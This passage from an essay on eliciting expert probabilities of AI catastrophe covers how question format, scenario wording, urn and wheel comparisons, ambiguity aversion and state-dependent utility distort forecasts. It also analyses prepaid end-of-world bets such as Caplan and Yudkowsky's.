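People often cite the tournament's expert medians as a reason to take AI risk seriously, so it matters whether experts are as easily swayed. In the same discussion, an employee of the institute, speaking in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

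Another commenter agreed about the direction but said that a smaller effect could still be very large. Suppose answering in odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, compared with nearly six for the public. The median for extinction caused by AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 among superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 among experts. Both groups would regard the risk as tiny, and the disagreement between them would almost disappear.

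The tournament's results give some support to the employee. Superforecasters' medians of 0.38% and 0.074% show that participants were willing to go below 1% and did not limit themselves to whole percentages. But experience with probability doesn't prevent every mistake. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports 31 answers of exactly zero to four of the tournament's extinction questions, 25 of them from superforecasters. Most of these respondents had probably rounded down, like the AI researchers who answered 0%.

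An expert who has settled on 5% can easily convert it to 1 in 20, and would probably give the same answer in either format. The format is more likely to affect people who make up a number on the spot. Many of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed may have done so, since only about a tenth of them had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The format could therefore matter more for that survey than for the tournament.

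Nobody seems to have published a test of this on experts or superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as forthcoming work.

### Better ways to ask

Morris describes two opposite errors that a better method would have to avoid. People usually treat the probability of a very unlikely event as zero. When asked to think about the event, they tend to give it too much weight, so asking the question can inflate the answer.

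Morris mainly suggests asking experts to compare the risk with known ones. An interviewer might start with death by lightning, at 1 in 300,000, and ask whether extinction through AI by 2100 is more or less likely. If the expert says "more likely", the interviewer moves up to the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, about 1 in 100. If the expert then says "less likely", the expert's probability lies between the two, and a risk of about 1 in 5,000 would be a sensible next comparison. Each answer narrows the range without requiring the expert to come up with a number.

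Comparison with known risks works only if the expert knows roughly how likely those risks are. Few people know how common death by lightning is, and telling them may anchor their answers, as the examples may have done in the public survey. The first comparison could also influence the rest, so a careful study would start some people with a common risk and others with a rare one. If the two groups then gave very different answers, the method would have failed to remove anchoring.

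Stan Pinsent, in a comment on Morris's post, suggests asking for the order of magnitude first. The expert chooses from ranges such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, then picks a figure within that range. Someone who chooses 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 might settle on 1 in 4,000, or 0.025%. This method requires no knowledge of lightning, and it gives small probabilities as much room on the page as large ones. But the list has to end somewhere, and people may assume that the middle of it is a normal answer. A list that ends at 1 in 10,000 could produce higher estimates than one that ends at 1 in a billion.

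Pinsent also suggests showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. His example is someone who gives a 1% probability to an existential disaster from biological causes and 0.8% to one from natural pandemics. The interviewer would point out that these answers imply natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk, and ask whether the person believes that.

An expert who gives the tournament's median answers, 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction, implies a 30% chance that a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity leaves almost nobody alive. (This assumes that extinction would be fast enough to count as a catastrophe.) For a superforecaster who gives that group's medians, 9% and 1%, the chance is 11%. Grilo points out that a fall to 5,000 people means losing 99.99994% of the population, and suspects that many forecasters had a loss of 99% to 99.99% in mind.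 He suggests also asking about intermediate death tolls and breaking extinction down into the steps that would lead to it. He expects this to lower the estimates.

An expert who thinks a 30% chance of extinction given a catastrophe is too high could lower the estimate for extinction or raise the one for catastrophe. The interviewer can influence the answers by choosing which implications to mention. People who answered 5% would probably lower their answers if told how unlikely they are to be struck by lightning, and people who answered 1 in 15 million would probably raise theirs if told how long mammal species last.

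Morris proposes two tests of whether any of these methods works. The first is whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves when they judge very unlikely events. The second uses simulated worlds, where researchers can check the answers against known probabilities. A good result in a simulation would show that people can handle small probabilities, but not that they know anything about AI.

Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat the second as if it were the first, which is a thousand times larger. Pinsent replies that people probably err mostly in one direction, saying 0.001% when they should say 0.000001%. If he is right, this rule would make policy too cautious.

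Analysts could also rely less on such numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) grants that expert judgement may be the best evidence available on an AI catastrophe, but argues that policymakers don't have to collect it as probabilities.

### Scenarios and vote shares in a newer panel

The institute now also runs a standing panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

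| If AI progress up to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. This change looks negligible in percentage points, although it is the largest in the table as a ratio.

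The same round suggests that the public uses the ends of the scale less than superforecasters do. The public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while superforecasters gave 70%. In 2022, the public had given a higher probability of extinction through AI than superforecasters had, at 2% compared with 0.38%. The samples and years differ, but discomfort with very high and very low probabilities would produce this pattern.

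All the figures in the table depend on what experts understand by "slow" and "rapid". In late 2025 the panel's first report drew criticism for a question that described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. According to the report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

Yarrow Bouchard, a forum writer, objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot, including robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. With nothing slower on the list, respondents might take it as the least that could happen and raise their expectations. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The institute agreed to make the "best match" wording clear in its results. That clarifies what the answers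 mean, but finding out whether the scenarios influenced them would require a comparison with answers to a differently worded list.

Bouchard also noticed that the question hadn't asked for a probability at all. It asked what percentage of the panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and a share b to choose it otherwise. The share that the expert should expect is

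pa + (1 − p)b.

If p is 23%, a is 90% and b is 20%, the predicted vote share is 36%. With the same a and b, an expert who predicts a vote share of 23% gives rapid progress a probability of only about 4%. The expert's probability and predicted vote share are equal only in special cases, such as when the expert trusts the whole panel to judge correctly.

Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to more than three pages, and one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted misreading it. Some of the answers behind the 23% are therefore probably predicted votes and others probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

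The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the question, arguing that in 2030 it can check predictions of the panel's vote, even if people still disagree about how fast progress has been. Karger added that predictions about the whole panel are useful because one stubborn expert's own view may not be. He also said that the report's main findings don't depend on this question. titotal accepts that some questions should be checkable and that the rest of the report may well be sound, but would first ask experts directly for the probability of each scenario, and then ask how they expect the panel to vote.

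## Inferring the probability from hypothetical choices

An expert who can't say whether a disaster has a 1% or a 5% chance may still be able to say which of two bets they prefer. Choice-based elicitation infers the probability from such preferences. Savage defended this approach in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), arguing that any satisfactory account of probability must deal with how people act when they are uncertain.

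### Asking, watching and imagining

Savage thought that asking a person which of two events they consider more probable was an unsatisfactory way to find out, partly because many people doubt that "more probable to me" has a clear meaning on its own. Even if it has one, the answer may reveal only how the person talks. A theory of decisions is concerned only with beliefs that affect what else the person does, and a suitable test should reveal those.

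In his example of a test, someone is about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. An investigator offers them a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good. If they pick the brown egg, they consider it more probable that the brown egg is good. The investigator also promises to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so that wanting a good breakfast can't influence the choice.

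Savage also described a method between these two, which is to ask what the person would do in such a situation without putting them in it. He considered this a compromise for a psychologist studying how people behave, since it is cheaper than offering real bets but less rigorous. But he mainly intended his theory as a set of standards that people could apply to their own decisions, and he thought hypothetical choices were exactly right for that purpose. Someone checking whether their own opinions are consistent only has to consider what they would choose.

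Real bets also take time and effort, and they cost a lot if the prizes are large. They can raise moral and legal problems, because participants might lose money. Savage mentions an experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee made sure that every participant would come out ahead, but kept this secret from them.

There is also a logical obstacle. Savage imagines a man who is hot and would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If an investigator offers him a choice of the three and he takes the swim, his choice doesn't show whether he prefers the shower to the beer. Offering him the shower or the beer afterwards doesn't help, because he is then choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer.

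W. Allen Wallis suggested a way round this to Savage. The man ranks all three options, knowing that the investigator will draw two of them at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. If he prefers the shower to the beer, ranking the beer higher can only hurt him, because he would get the beer whenever that pair came up. The investigator learns the whole order but has to provide only one treat. This works as long as the man thinks every pair has a real chance of coming up and the draw doesn't change what he wants.

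Experimenters use the same principle to pay for long series of choices. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, had members of the Dutch public choose repeatedly between bets. For half of the participants, the researchers picked one of their choices at random and played it for a possible prize of €15.

### From preferences to "more probable than"

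Savage turned the egg test into a definition. Take two outcomes, f and f′, such as winning $1,000 and winning nothing, and assume that the person prefers f. Write f_A for the bet that gives f if event A happens and f′ if it doesn't, and f_B for the same bet on event B. Then

A ≤ B exactly when f_A ≤ f_B.

On the left, "≤" means "is not more probable than", and on the right it means "is not preferred to". So someone considers B more probable than A if they would rather have the prize depend on B than on A.

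This definition would be useless if the answer depended on the prize. Savage's postulate P4 therefore requires a person who would rather stake one prize on B to prefer B for any other prize too. Savage concedes that people may break this rule when a prize is too small to be worth thinking about. For example, someone might choose one egg carelessly for a penny but choose the other after careful thought for a dollar. The definition also assumes that the prize is worth as much to the person whichever event happens.

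Postulate P5 requires the person to prefer at least one outcome to another. Without such a preference, they would be indifferent between all bets, and every event would count as equally probable.

Together with Savage's earlier postulates about preference, these two ensure that "more probable than" has the properties it should. For example, suppose an expert prefers a bet on an AI disaster caused by loss of control to a bet on one caused by misuse. If both bets also pay the prize when no disaster happens, the expert should still prefer the first, because the added chance of winning is the same for both. The postulates also imply that if A is more probable than B, then "not B" is more probable than "not A".

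### How coin tosses turn an ordering into a number

To get percentages from an ordering of events, Savage added a postulate he called P6′. Under this postulate, if a person considers C more probable than B, it must be possible to divide everything that might happen into events so small that adding any one of them to B still leaves B less probable than C.

Savage justified this with coin tosses. A coin tossed n times can produce 2ⁿ sequences of heads and tails, and each sequence becomes very improbable as n grows. If someone would definitely rather bet on C than on B, they should still prefer C when the bet on B also pays out for one particular sequence of, say, 30 tosses.

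The sequences can then be used to measure an expert's probability. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally probable sequences. An expert might prefer betting on a disaster to betting on a list of 61 sequences, but prefer betting on a list of 62 to betting on the disaster. Their probability of the disaster then lies between 61/1,024 and 62/1,024, or about 6%. Twenty tosses give more than a million sequences and narrow the range to about a millionth. Savage proved that exactly one set of numerical probabilities fits an ordering that satisfies his postulates. The proof doesn't require the coin to be perfectly fair, since P6′ only requires each sequence to be improbable enough.

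Interviewers can also use P6′ to question experts who say that the chance of a disaster is 0%. If these experts would rather have a bet that wins a prize if the disaster happens than no bet, they consider the disaster possible, and P6′ then implies that they consider some long run of heads less probable than the disaster. An interviewer could ask whether they would rather bet on the disaster or on 20 heads in a row, which has a chance of about one in a million. Experts who choose the disaster probably rounded their answer down to 0%.

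### An AI disaster against an urn of 1,000 balls

An urn is more practical than lists of coin sequences. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) describes an imaginary urn of 1,000 balls in two colours, from which someone draws one ball at random. The interviewer offers the expert a choice between two bets with the same prize, one on the event and one on drawing a red ball, and changes the number of red balls until the expert has no preference. The share of red balls at that point is the matching probability.

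The interviewer first has to define the event. The manual recommends checking that a clairvoyant could tell whether the event will happen without asking what the question means. "An AI disaster that kills a million people by the end of 2040" fails this test because it doesn't specify what counts as AI causing a death or who will decide. Both bets should also pay on the same date, or an expert might choose the urn just to get the money sooner.

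An interviewer can find the matching probability by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. A session with an expert who considers this disaster unlikely might go as follows.

| Red balls out of 1,000 | The expert would rather bet on | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Red ball | 0 to 500 |
| 250 | Red ball | 0 to 250 |
| 125 | Red ball | 0 to 125 |
| 62 | Red ball | 0 to 62 |
| 31 | Disaster | 31 to 62 |
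| 46 | Red ball | 31 to 46 |
| 38 | Disaster | 38 to 46 |
| 42 | No preference | 42 |

The matching probability is 42/1,000, or 4.2%. Ten questions are always enough to narrow the range to a single ball.

Since both bets offer the same prize, the interviewer doesn't need to know how much the expert wants it. Write P for the expert's probability of the disaster, q for the share of red balls, and u(W) and u(L) for the utility of winning and of not winning. Indifference means that

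P·u(W) + (1 − P)·u(L) = q·u(W) + (1 − q)·u(L).

This simplifies to P = q whatever the two utilities are, provided the expert prefers winning.

Halving never revisits an earlier answer, so an expert who misreads the third question and picks the disaster can't end up below 12.5%. If the bets are real, halving also gives the expert a reason to cheat. Choosing the disaster when the urn is better leads to later questions with more red balls, and one of those may be the question that pays. An investigator can remove this temptation by fixing all the questions in advance.

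### The probability wheel and the interview around it

Decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute routinely used a physical version of this comparison. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes the institute's practice, and the manual that followed explains it in detail.

The probability wheel is a disc with an orange sector and a blue one, and a fixed pointer in the middle. The expert chooses between a bet on the event and a bet that the wheel will stop with the pointer in the orange sector. The interviewer adjusts the size of the orange sector until the expert finds the two bets equally attractive. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* found adjusting the wheel slightly more accurate than fixing the wheel and adjusting the event.

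Stael von Holstein and Matheson prefer the wheel to the urn because people find the wheel easier to picture. It also keeps the opposite event in view, since enlarging the orange sector shrinks the blue one. But small sectors are hard to tell apart, so the two recommend the wheel mainly for probabilities between 10% and 90%. Many estimates of AI catastrophe fall below that range. A probability of 5% takes up 18 degrees of the wheel, and 0.1% takes up about a third of a degree.

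For rarer events, the manual suggests comparisons with known chances, such as ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000). It also suggests a royal flush in poker, but gives the chance as roughly 1 in 65,000 instead of about 1 in 650,000. An interviewer who relied on that figure would record a probability ten times too high.

The questions about bets come in the middle of a longer interview. The interviewer first asks whether the expert has any reason to distort the answer, agrees on the definition with the expert, and draws out information the expert may have overlooked. To draw it out, the interviewer may describe an extreme outcome as if it had already happened and ask the expert to explain how it came about. The first bets should be easy, with far too little orange and then far too much, so that the expert gets used to the task. Afterwards the interviewer checks the result with new pairs of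 bets that the expert should find equally attractive.

The manual includes a sample interview, closely modelled on a real one, in which a marketing man called Ed estimates the sales of a new machine. Ed dislikes betting that sales will fall below 800 units because he wants the project to go ahead. The interviewer asks him to imagine that he has been promoted to another part of the company and is only watching, and Ed then answers. AI experts may be similarly reluctant to win money from a disaster that kills a million people. An employee of an AI company might also hesitate to bet against the company's safety work.

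### De Finetti's price as an alternative

With de Finetti's ticket, the expert only has to name a fair price, so one answer replaces a series of comparisons. Savage objected that this works only if the stakes are tiny or each extra dollar is worth the same to the expert.

The effect can be large when the stakes are large. Imagine an expert with $20,000 in savings who considers a disaster 6% likely and whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, so each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. A ticket that pays $10,000 if the disaster happens has an expected value of $600. This expert would pay at most about $490 for it, because they might lose the money they paid. They would want at least about $800 to sell such a ticket, because they might have to pay out $10,000.

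Someone who took these prices as probabilities would get 4.9% from the first and 8% from the second, although the expert's probability is 6% in both cases. With a $10 ticket the difference would nearly disappear, but few experts would think hard about a bet that small. The urn avoids the problem because neither bet requires the expert to pay anything.

### Tired experts and vague preferences

A typical interview of the kind the manual describes takes 30 to 90 minutes. At that rate, interviewing all 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey would take roughly 1,400 to 4,200 hours, for one uncertain quantity each. Stael von Holstein and Matheson also warn that it can be hard to keep people motivated. In their sample interview, Ed is indifferent between betting on sales above 1,000 units and betting on orange on a wheel that is 45% orange. When the interviewer returns to the same bet later,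 Ed is indifferent at 65%.

Researchers can automate the comparisons to save time. Dimmock and colleagues' participants answered on their own computers and averaged about five minutes for three matching probabilities. But the manual advises against questionnaires and computer interviews for people new to the method, because nobody is there to notice a misunderstanding.

Many people will also have no preference over a wide range of urns. Savage's postulates imply that a person can determine their probability for an event to any degree of accuracy, but he admitted that he could only roughly estimate his own probability of a Democrat becoming the next president.

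Suppose an expert has no preference between betting on a catastrophe and betting on drawing a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls when anywhere from 20 to 80 of them are red. The recorded probability then depends on which number in that range the interviewer reaches first. An interviewer who starts at 500 red balls and keeps halving will stop at 62 and record 6.2%, while one who starts at 1 and keeps doubling will stop at 32 and record 3.2%. The interviewer can detect the problem by adding a few red balls after the expert reports no preference. If the expert considered the two bets equally good, one extra red ball would make the urn the better bet. If ten extra balls make no difference, it is more honest to find both ends of the range and record "2% to 8%".

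Dimmock and colleagues found each participant's matching probability, then changed the known chance to test how firm their preferences were. When they raised the chance by a fifth, the bet with known odds should have become the better one, but 19.7% of people chose the other bet. When they lowered it by a fifth, 34.1% still chose the known odds. These figures somewhat overstate the inconsistency, because a coding error gave about a third of participants check questions that were too close to their original choice. The rate was similar in a laboratory study they cite, where students faced the same pair of bets twice within ten minutes and chose inconsistently 29% of the time.

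In Dimmock and colleagues' study, the half of the sample who made hypothetical choices gave less useful answers than those who could win money. Almost all of the difference came from people with little education, so it may not apply to AI researchers. But it suggests that hypothetical choices can be a poor substitute for real ones when the question is complicated and the person has little reason to concentrate.

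### Ellsberg's paradox

In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that conflicts with Savage's theory. Unlike the slips and vagueness discussed so far, this conflict arises even when people choose carefully and have clear preferences. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* treats Ellsberg's challenge as internal criticism because it came from scholars who accepted subjective probability in principle.

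In Dimmock and colleagues' version, people choose between two urns, each containing 100 purple and yellow balls. They are told that one urn has 50 of each, but not how many of each are in the other. They win €15 if they draw a purple ball from the urn they choose. In the first round, 68% chose the urn with known contents, 22% chose the other one, and the rest had no preference.

Most people still prefer the known urn when the winning colour changes from purple to yellow. By Savage's definition, they therefore consider each colour less than 50% probable in the unknown urn. But the ball must be one or the other, so the two probabilities have to add up to 100%. The participants could choose a different winning colour, and only about 1% did, which suggests that they had no favourite colour and didn't suspect a trick.

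Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of betting on unknown odds, would explain these choices. Someone may consider purple and yellow equally likely in the unknown urn and still prefer to bet on the known one. Their choices then reflect both their beliefs and their dislike of unknown odds, but Savage's definition treats the choices as reflecting belief alone.

The urn procedure for an AI disaster has this structure, because the urn has known odds and the disaster doesn't. An expert who dislikes unknown odds may choose the urn even when they think the disaster is somewhat more likely than drawing a red ball. The matching probability will then be too low.

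### Measuring the gap

The interviewer can detect this problem with a second series of questions, which offers the same prize if the disaster does *not* happen by the end of 2040, again compared with drawing a red ball. An expert who was indifferent at 42 red balls in the first series should now be indifferent at 958. If they are instead indifferent at 850, their two matching probabilities are 4.2% and 85%, which add up to 89.2% rather than 100%. The shortfall of 10.8 percentage points measures the expert's aversion to betting on AI either way.

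Dimmock and colleagues measured the gap with events whose probability is clear from symmetry. Besides the two-colour urns, they used an urn with balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. A bet that wins on one colour should have a 10% chance, and a bet that wins on any of the other nine should have a 90% chance. For each bet, they looked for the known chance of winning that each participant found equally attractive.

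| Probability by symmetry | Mean matching probability | Median matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 39% |
| 90% | 69% | 89% |

The means for an event and its opposite add up to 80% for the two-colour urn and 91% for the ten-colour urn. Ambiguity aversion alone would have lowered all three means, but the mean for the 10% event is above 20%. People also seem to treat unknown chances as closer to fifty-fifty than they are. Dimmock and colleagues call this a-insensitivity, and it makes unlikely events more attractive to bet on. An urn procedure might therefore overstate the probability of an unlikely AI disaster.

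The medians show that many participants did much better than the means suggest. Half of the participants gave the 10% event a matching probability of 10% or less, so correcting everyone by the group's average would distort the answers of people who did not have this bias.

Dimmock and colleagues describe each person's answers with a straight line. If p is the probability by symmetry and m is the matching probability, then

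m = c + sp.

The slope s is 1 for someone who responds fully to differences in probability, and lower for someone who treats everything as closer to fifty-fifty. The matching probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 2c + s, so the gap is

b = 1 − s − 2c.

This is their index of ambiguity aversion, which averaged 0.12. The average slope was 0.59.

A gap of zero doesn't prove the answers are free of bias. If c is 0.1 and s is 0.8, a 10% event gets a matching probability of 18% and its opposite gets 82%. These add up to 100%, but the first is almost twice the correct 10%.

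### Correcting for it

Someone who knows a person's c and s can work backwards from the matching probability to the belief:

p = (m − c) / s.

With the average values from the Dutch sample (c is about 0.145), a matching probability of 30% becomes a belief of about 26%. The same formula turns the expert's 4.2% into about −17%, which is not a possible probability. The line summarises answers about events with chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. It can't be right close to zero, because it gives an impossible event a matching probability of 14.5%.

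Using the expert's own answers about both the disaster and its opposite is more promising. The unknown c then cancels out, and

p = 1/2 + (m(disaster) − m(no disaster)) / 2s.

The slope still matters a great deal. The expert's answers of 4.2% and 85% give the following results.

| Slope s | Corrected probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 0.95 | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.1% |
| 0.85 | 2.5% |

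Scaling the two answers up so that they add to 100% gives 4.7%. All of these corrections remove the gap, but the highest result is almost four times the lowest, and the two answers alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

To estimate the slope, a researcher needs events whose probability is already known, such as draws from the ten-colour urn. An AI disaster has no symmetry like the urn's from which to work out its probability, so the researcher would have to estimate the slope from choices about something else, and people don't treat all unknown odds alike. Among Dimmock and colleagues' participants, ambiguity aversion measured with coloured balls was linked to staying out of the stock market only for those who felt they knew little about investing. An AI researcher might dislike betting on an urn with unknown contents but be happy to bet on AI.

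Researchers also know least about these attitudes when probabilities are small. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu report in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes* that earlier studies had virtually ignored rare events, partly because people need a large incentive to take them seriously. Their participants could win or lose €300, twenty times the prize in the Dutch study.

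## Why bets on extinction mislead, and what can replace them

The urn procedure gives the right answer only if the prize is worth the same to the expert whichever event happens. A bet on extinction fails this condition, because nobody would be left to spend the money. An expert could think extinction quite likely and still see no point in a bet that pays out only then.

Winnings from a bet on extinction would be worthless if extinction happened. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of a prize depends on which event has happened. Hypothetical bets have the same problem, because an expert compares them by thinking about what the winnings would be worth.

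### How far off the answer is

Suppose the expert's probability of a catastrophe is P. The prize has a value of 1 to them if there is no catastrophe and k if there is one. A bet on the catastrophe is then worth Pk. A bet on drawing a red ball, where q is the share of red balls, can pay out with or without a catastrophe, so it is worth q(Pk + 1 − P). The expert is indifferent when

q = Pk / (Pk + 1 − P).

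In terms of odds, this is

q / (1 − q) = k × P / (1 − P).

The interviewer infers odds that are k times the expert's actual odds. An expert who believes the probability is 10% holds odds of 1 to 9. If k is 0.01, the inferred odds are 1 to 900, and the interviewer records a probability of about 0.11%.

| Value of the prize in a catastrophe (k) | Recorded if the expert believes 10% | Recorded if the expert believes 50% |
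|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 0.99% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

An expert might have a k slightly above zero because they expect to have a few weeks to spend the money, or because the question counts a world with 5,000 survivors as extinction. Small differences in k can reverse the order of two experts. An expert who believes the probability of extinction is 50% and has a k of 0.01 comes out at 0.99%, below one who believes it is 10% and has a k of 0.1.

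The check for ambiguity aversion doesn't detect the error. If the expert also bets on there being no catastrophe, the matching probability is (1 − P) / (Pk + 1 − P), or 99.89% in the example. The two answers add up to exactly 100%, so they are coherent even though both are badly wrong.

For disasters that people survive, bets can instead overstate the probability. An AI researcher with $200,000, mostly in shares of AI companies, might expect to have $50,000 left after a disaster that kills a million people. If their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, a small prize is worth four times as much to them after the disaster as it would be without one. Their bets would then imply a probability of about 20%, even though they believe it is 6%.

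Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed such cases in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which appears in a 1999 book by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld. Bets against a lottery reveal an expert's true probability if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the expert, or if the expert has no other stake in the event. The second condition fails for extinction, because everyone has a stake in it.

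### Why more bets don't solve the problem

The economist Robert Aumann put a similar case to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987). A man's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a version in which the husband is a surgeon and his wife wants his honest view of her chances before she decides.

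Suppose he thinks the operation has a 50% chance of failing. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, his bets imply a 33% chance of failure. If nothing would matter to him after her death, they imply 0%. In both cases his choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so an investigator cannot tell from them that anything is wrong.

Some reactions are easier to detect, because an interviewer can change the size of the prize and see whether the person switches bets. In another of Baccelli's variations, the husband would become more cautious with money after his wife's death, when a prize of x would be worth only √x to him. If the prize is 100, he would rather bet on a 10% event that can occur only if she lives than on the 50% chance that she dies, because 10% of 100 is more than 50% of 10. If the prize is 9, he would choose the other bet, because 10% of 9 is less than 50% of 3.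 Savage's postulate P4 rules out such a switch.

In general, choices depend only on the probability of each event multiplied by the value of the prize if that event happens. An expert who thinks extinction is 10% likely and has a k of 0.01 makes the same bets as one who thinks it is 0.11% likely and values the prize equally either way. To tell them apart, the investigator has to assume something about k. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls state-independent utility a tacit convention of Savage's method, because Savage's axioms don't imply it.

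Savage's own answer was to describe the prizes more fully. The husband would be betting for "$50 and my wife is alive" or "$50 and my wife is dead" instead of just $50. As Baccelli objects, Savage's theory then requires preferences about impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and my wife is alive" even if she dies.

Another approach, by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, is to measure k separately with questions that supply the probabilities. An interviewer could ask, "Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were 50%. Would you rather win $100 if it happened, or $1 if it didn't?" An expert who is indifferent between the two values money one-hundredth as much in a catastrophe, so k is about 0.01. The interviewer can then correct the matching probability of 0.11% to 10%.

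The correction depends heavily on k. If the interviewer estimated k at 0.02 instead, the result would be 5.3%. If k is zero, no correction is possible, because every belief from just above 0% to just below 100% produces the same bets. The expert must also reason as if they believed 50%, whatever they actually believe, and nobody can observe them doing this. Baccelli concludes that a complete solution always needs preferences of this kind, which choices alone don't reveal.

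Even such questions don't always determine a unique probability. In *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, Karni and Mongin (2000) found that the system by Karni and Schmeidler guarantees one, but an earlier version by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind doesn't, because it relies on an arbitrarily chosen probability.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

Money received before a catastrophe keeps its normal value. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could end the world, used this idea to design a bet. Caplan (2017) announced that he had paid Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human aims hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world hasn't ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

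At first sight the bet implies a probability of 50%, since Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and risks having to repay $200. But he gets the money 13 years earlier. Suppose that, leaving the end of the world aside, he considers a dollar in 2017 as good as (1 + r)¹³ dollars in 2030, after inflation. He breaks even if

P = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

| Yearly real interest rate (r) | Break-even probability of the world ending by 2030 |
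|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

If money were his only motive and his rate were 2%, accepting the bet would show that he thought the chance was at least 35%. A single bet only sets a limit on his probability. Finding the actual figure would take a series of offers with different repayments.

The table also assumes that the alternative to the bet is spending the money. If Caplan would otherwise have saved his $100, his probability of extinction doesn't affect whether he should bet. Both his savings and his winnings are worthless if the world ends, so he only has to compare what they would be worth if it doesn't. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan accordingly calls the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 in savings would double by 2030.

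The same is true for the pessimist. If Yudkowsky could borrow at a real rate of 2%, he could get $100 in 2017 and owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200. Since a bank loan also goes unpaid if everyone dies, he would be better off with the loan however likely he thought extinction was.

Yudkowsky also accepted the bet because he strongly prefers that the world survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning every public bet. The terms required Caplan to announce this motive. His acceptance is therefore weak evidence of the probability he assigned to extinction.

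Interest rates matter less for shorter bets. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet between Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, and a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. The sceptic gave PauseAI €10,000, and Colbourn or his heirs will repay €20,000, adjusted for inflation since April 2024, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. Doubling the money in less than four years is a real return of about 21% a year. The break-even probability of extinction is 46% at an interest rate of 2%, and still about 29% at a rate of 10%.

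This looks like better evidence of belief than the bet with Yudkowsky, because most people can borrow more cheaply than that. But the money went to a campaign. Someone who thinks the next few years will decide whether AI is safe might value €10,000 for campaigning now far more than €20,000 later, even if they thought a catastrophe by 2027 unlikely. Colbourn also made a smaller bet with Caplan, who says in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still there in 2030.

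Prepaid bets are least useful for small probabilities. A 0.1% chance of extinction over 13 years changes a fair repayment as much as a 0.008 percentage point change in the yearly interest rate. Nobody knows how much they discount future money that precisely. The optimist also has to trust that the pessimist will be able and willing to pay, and a small doubt about this affects the fair repayment more than a 0.1% chance of extinction does.

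### Choosing which hazard to remove

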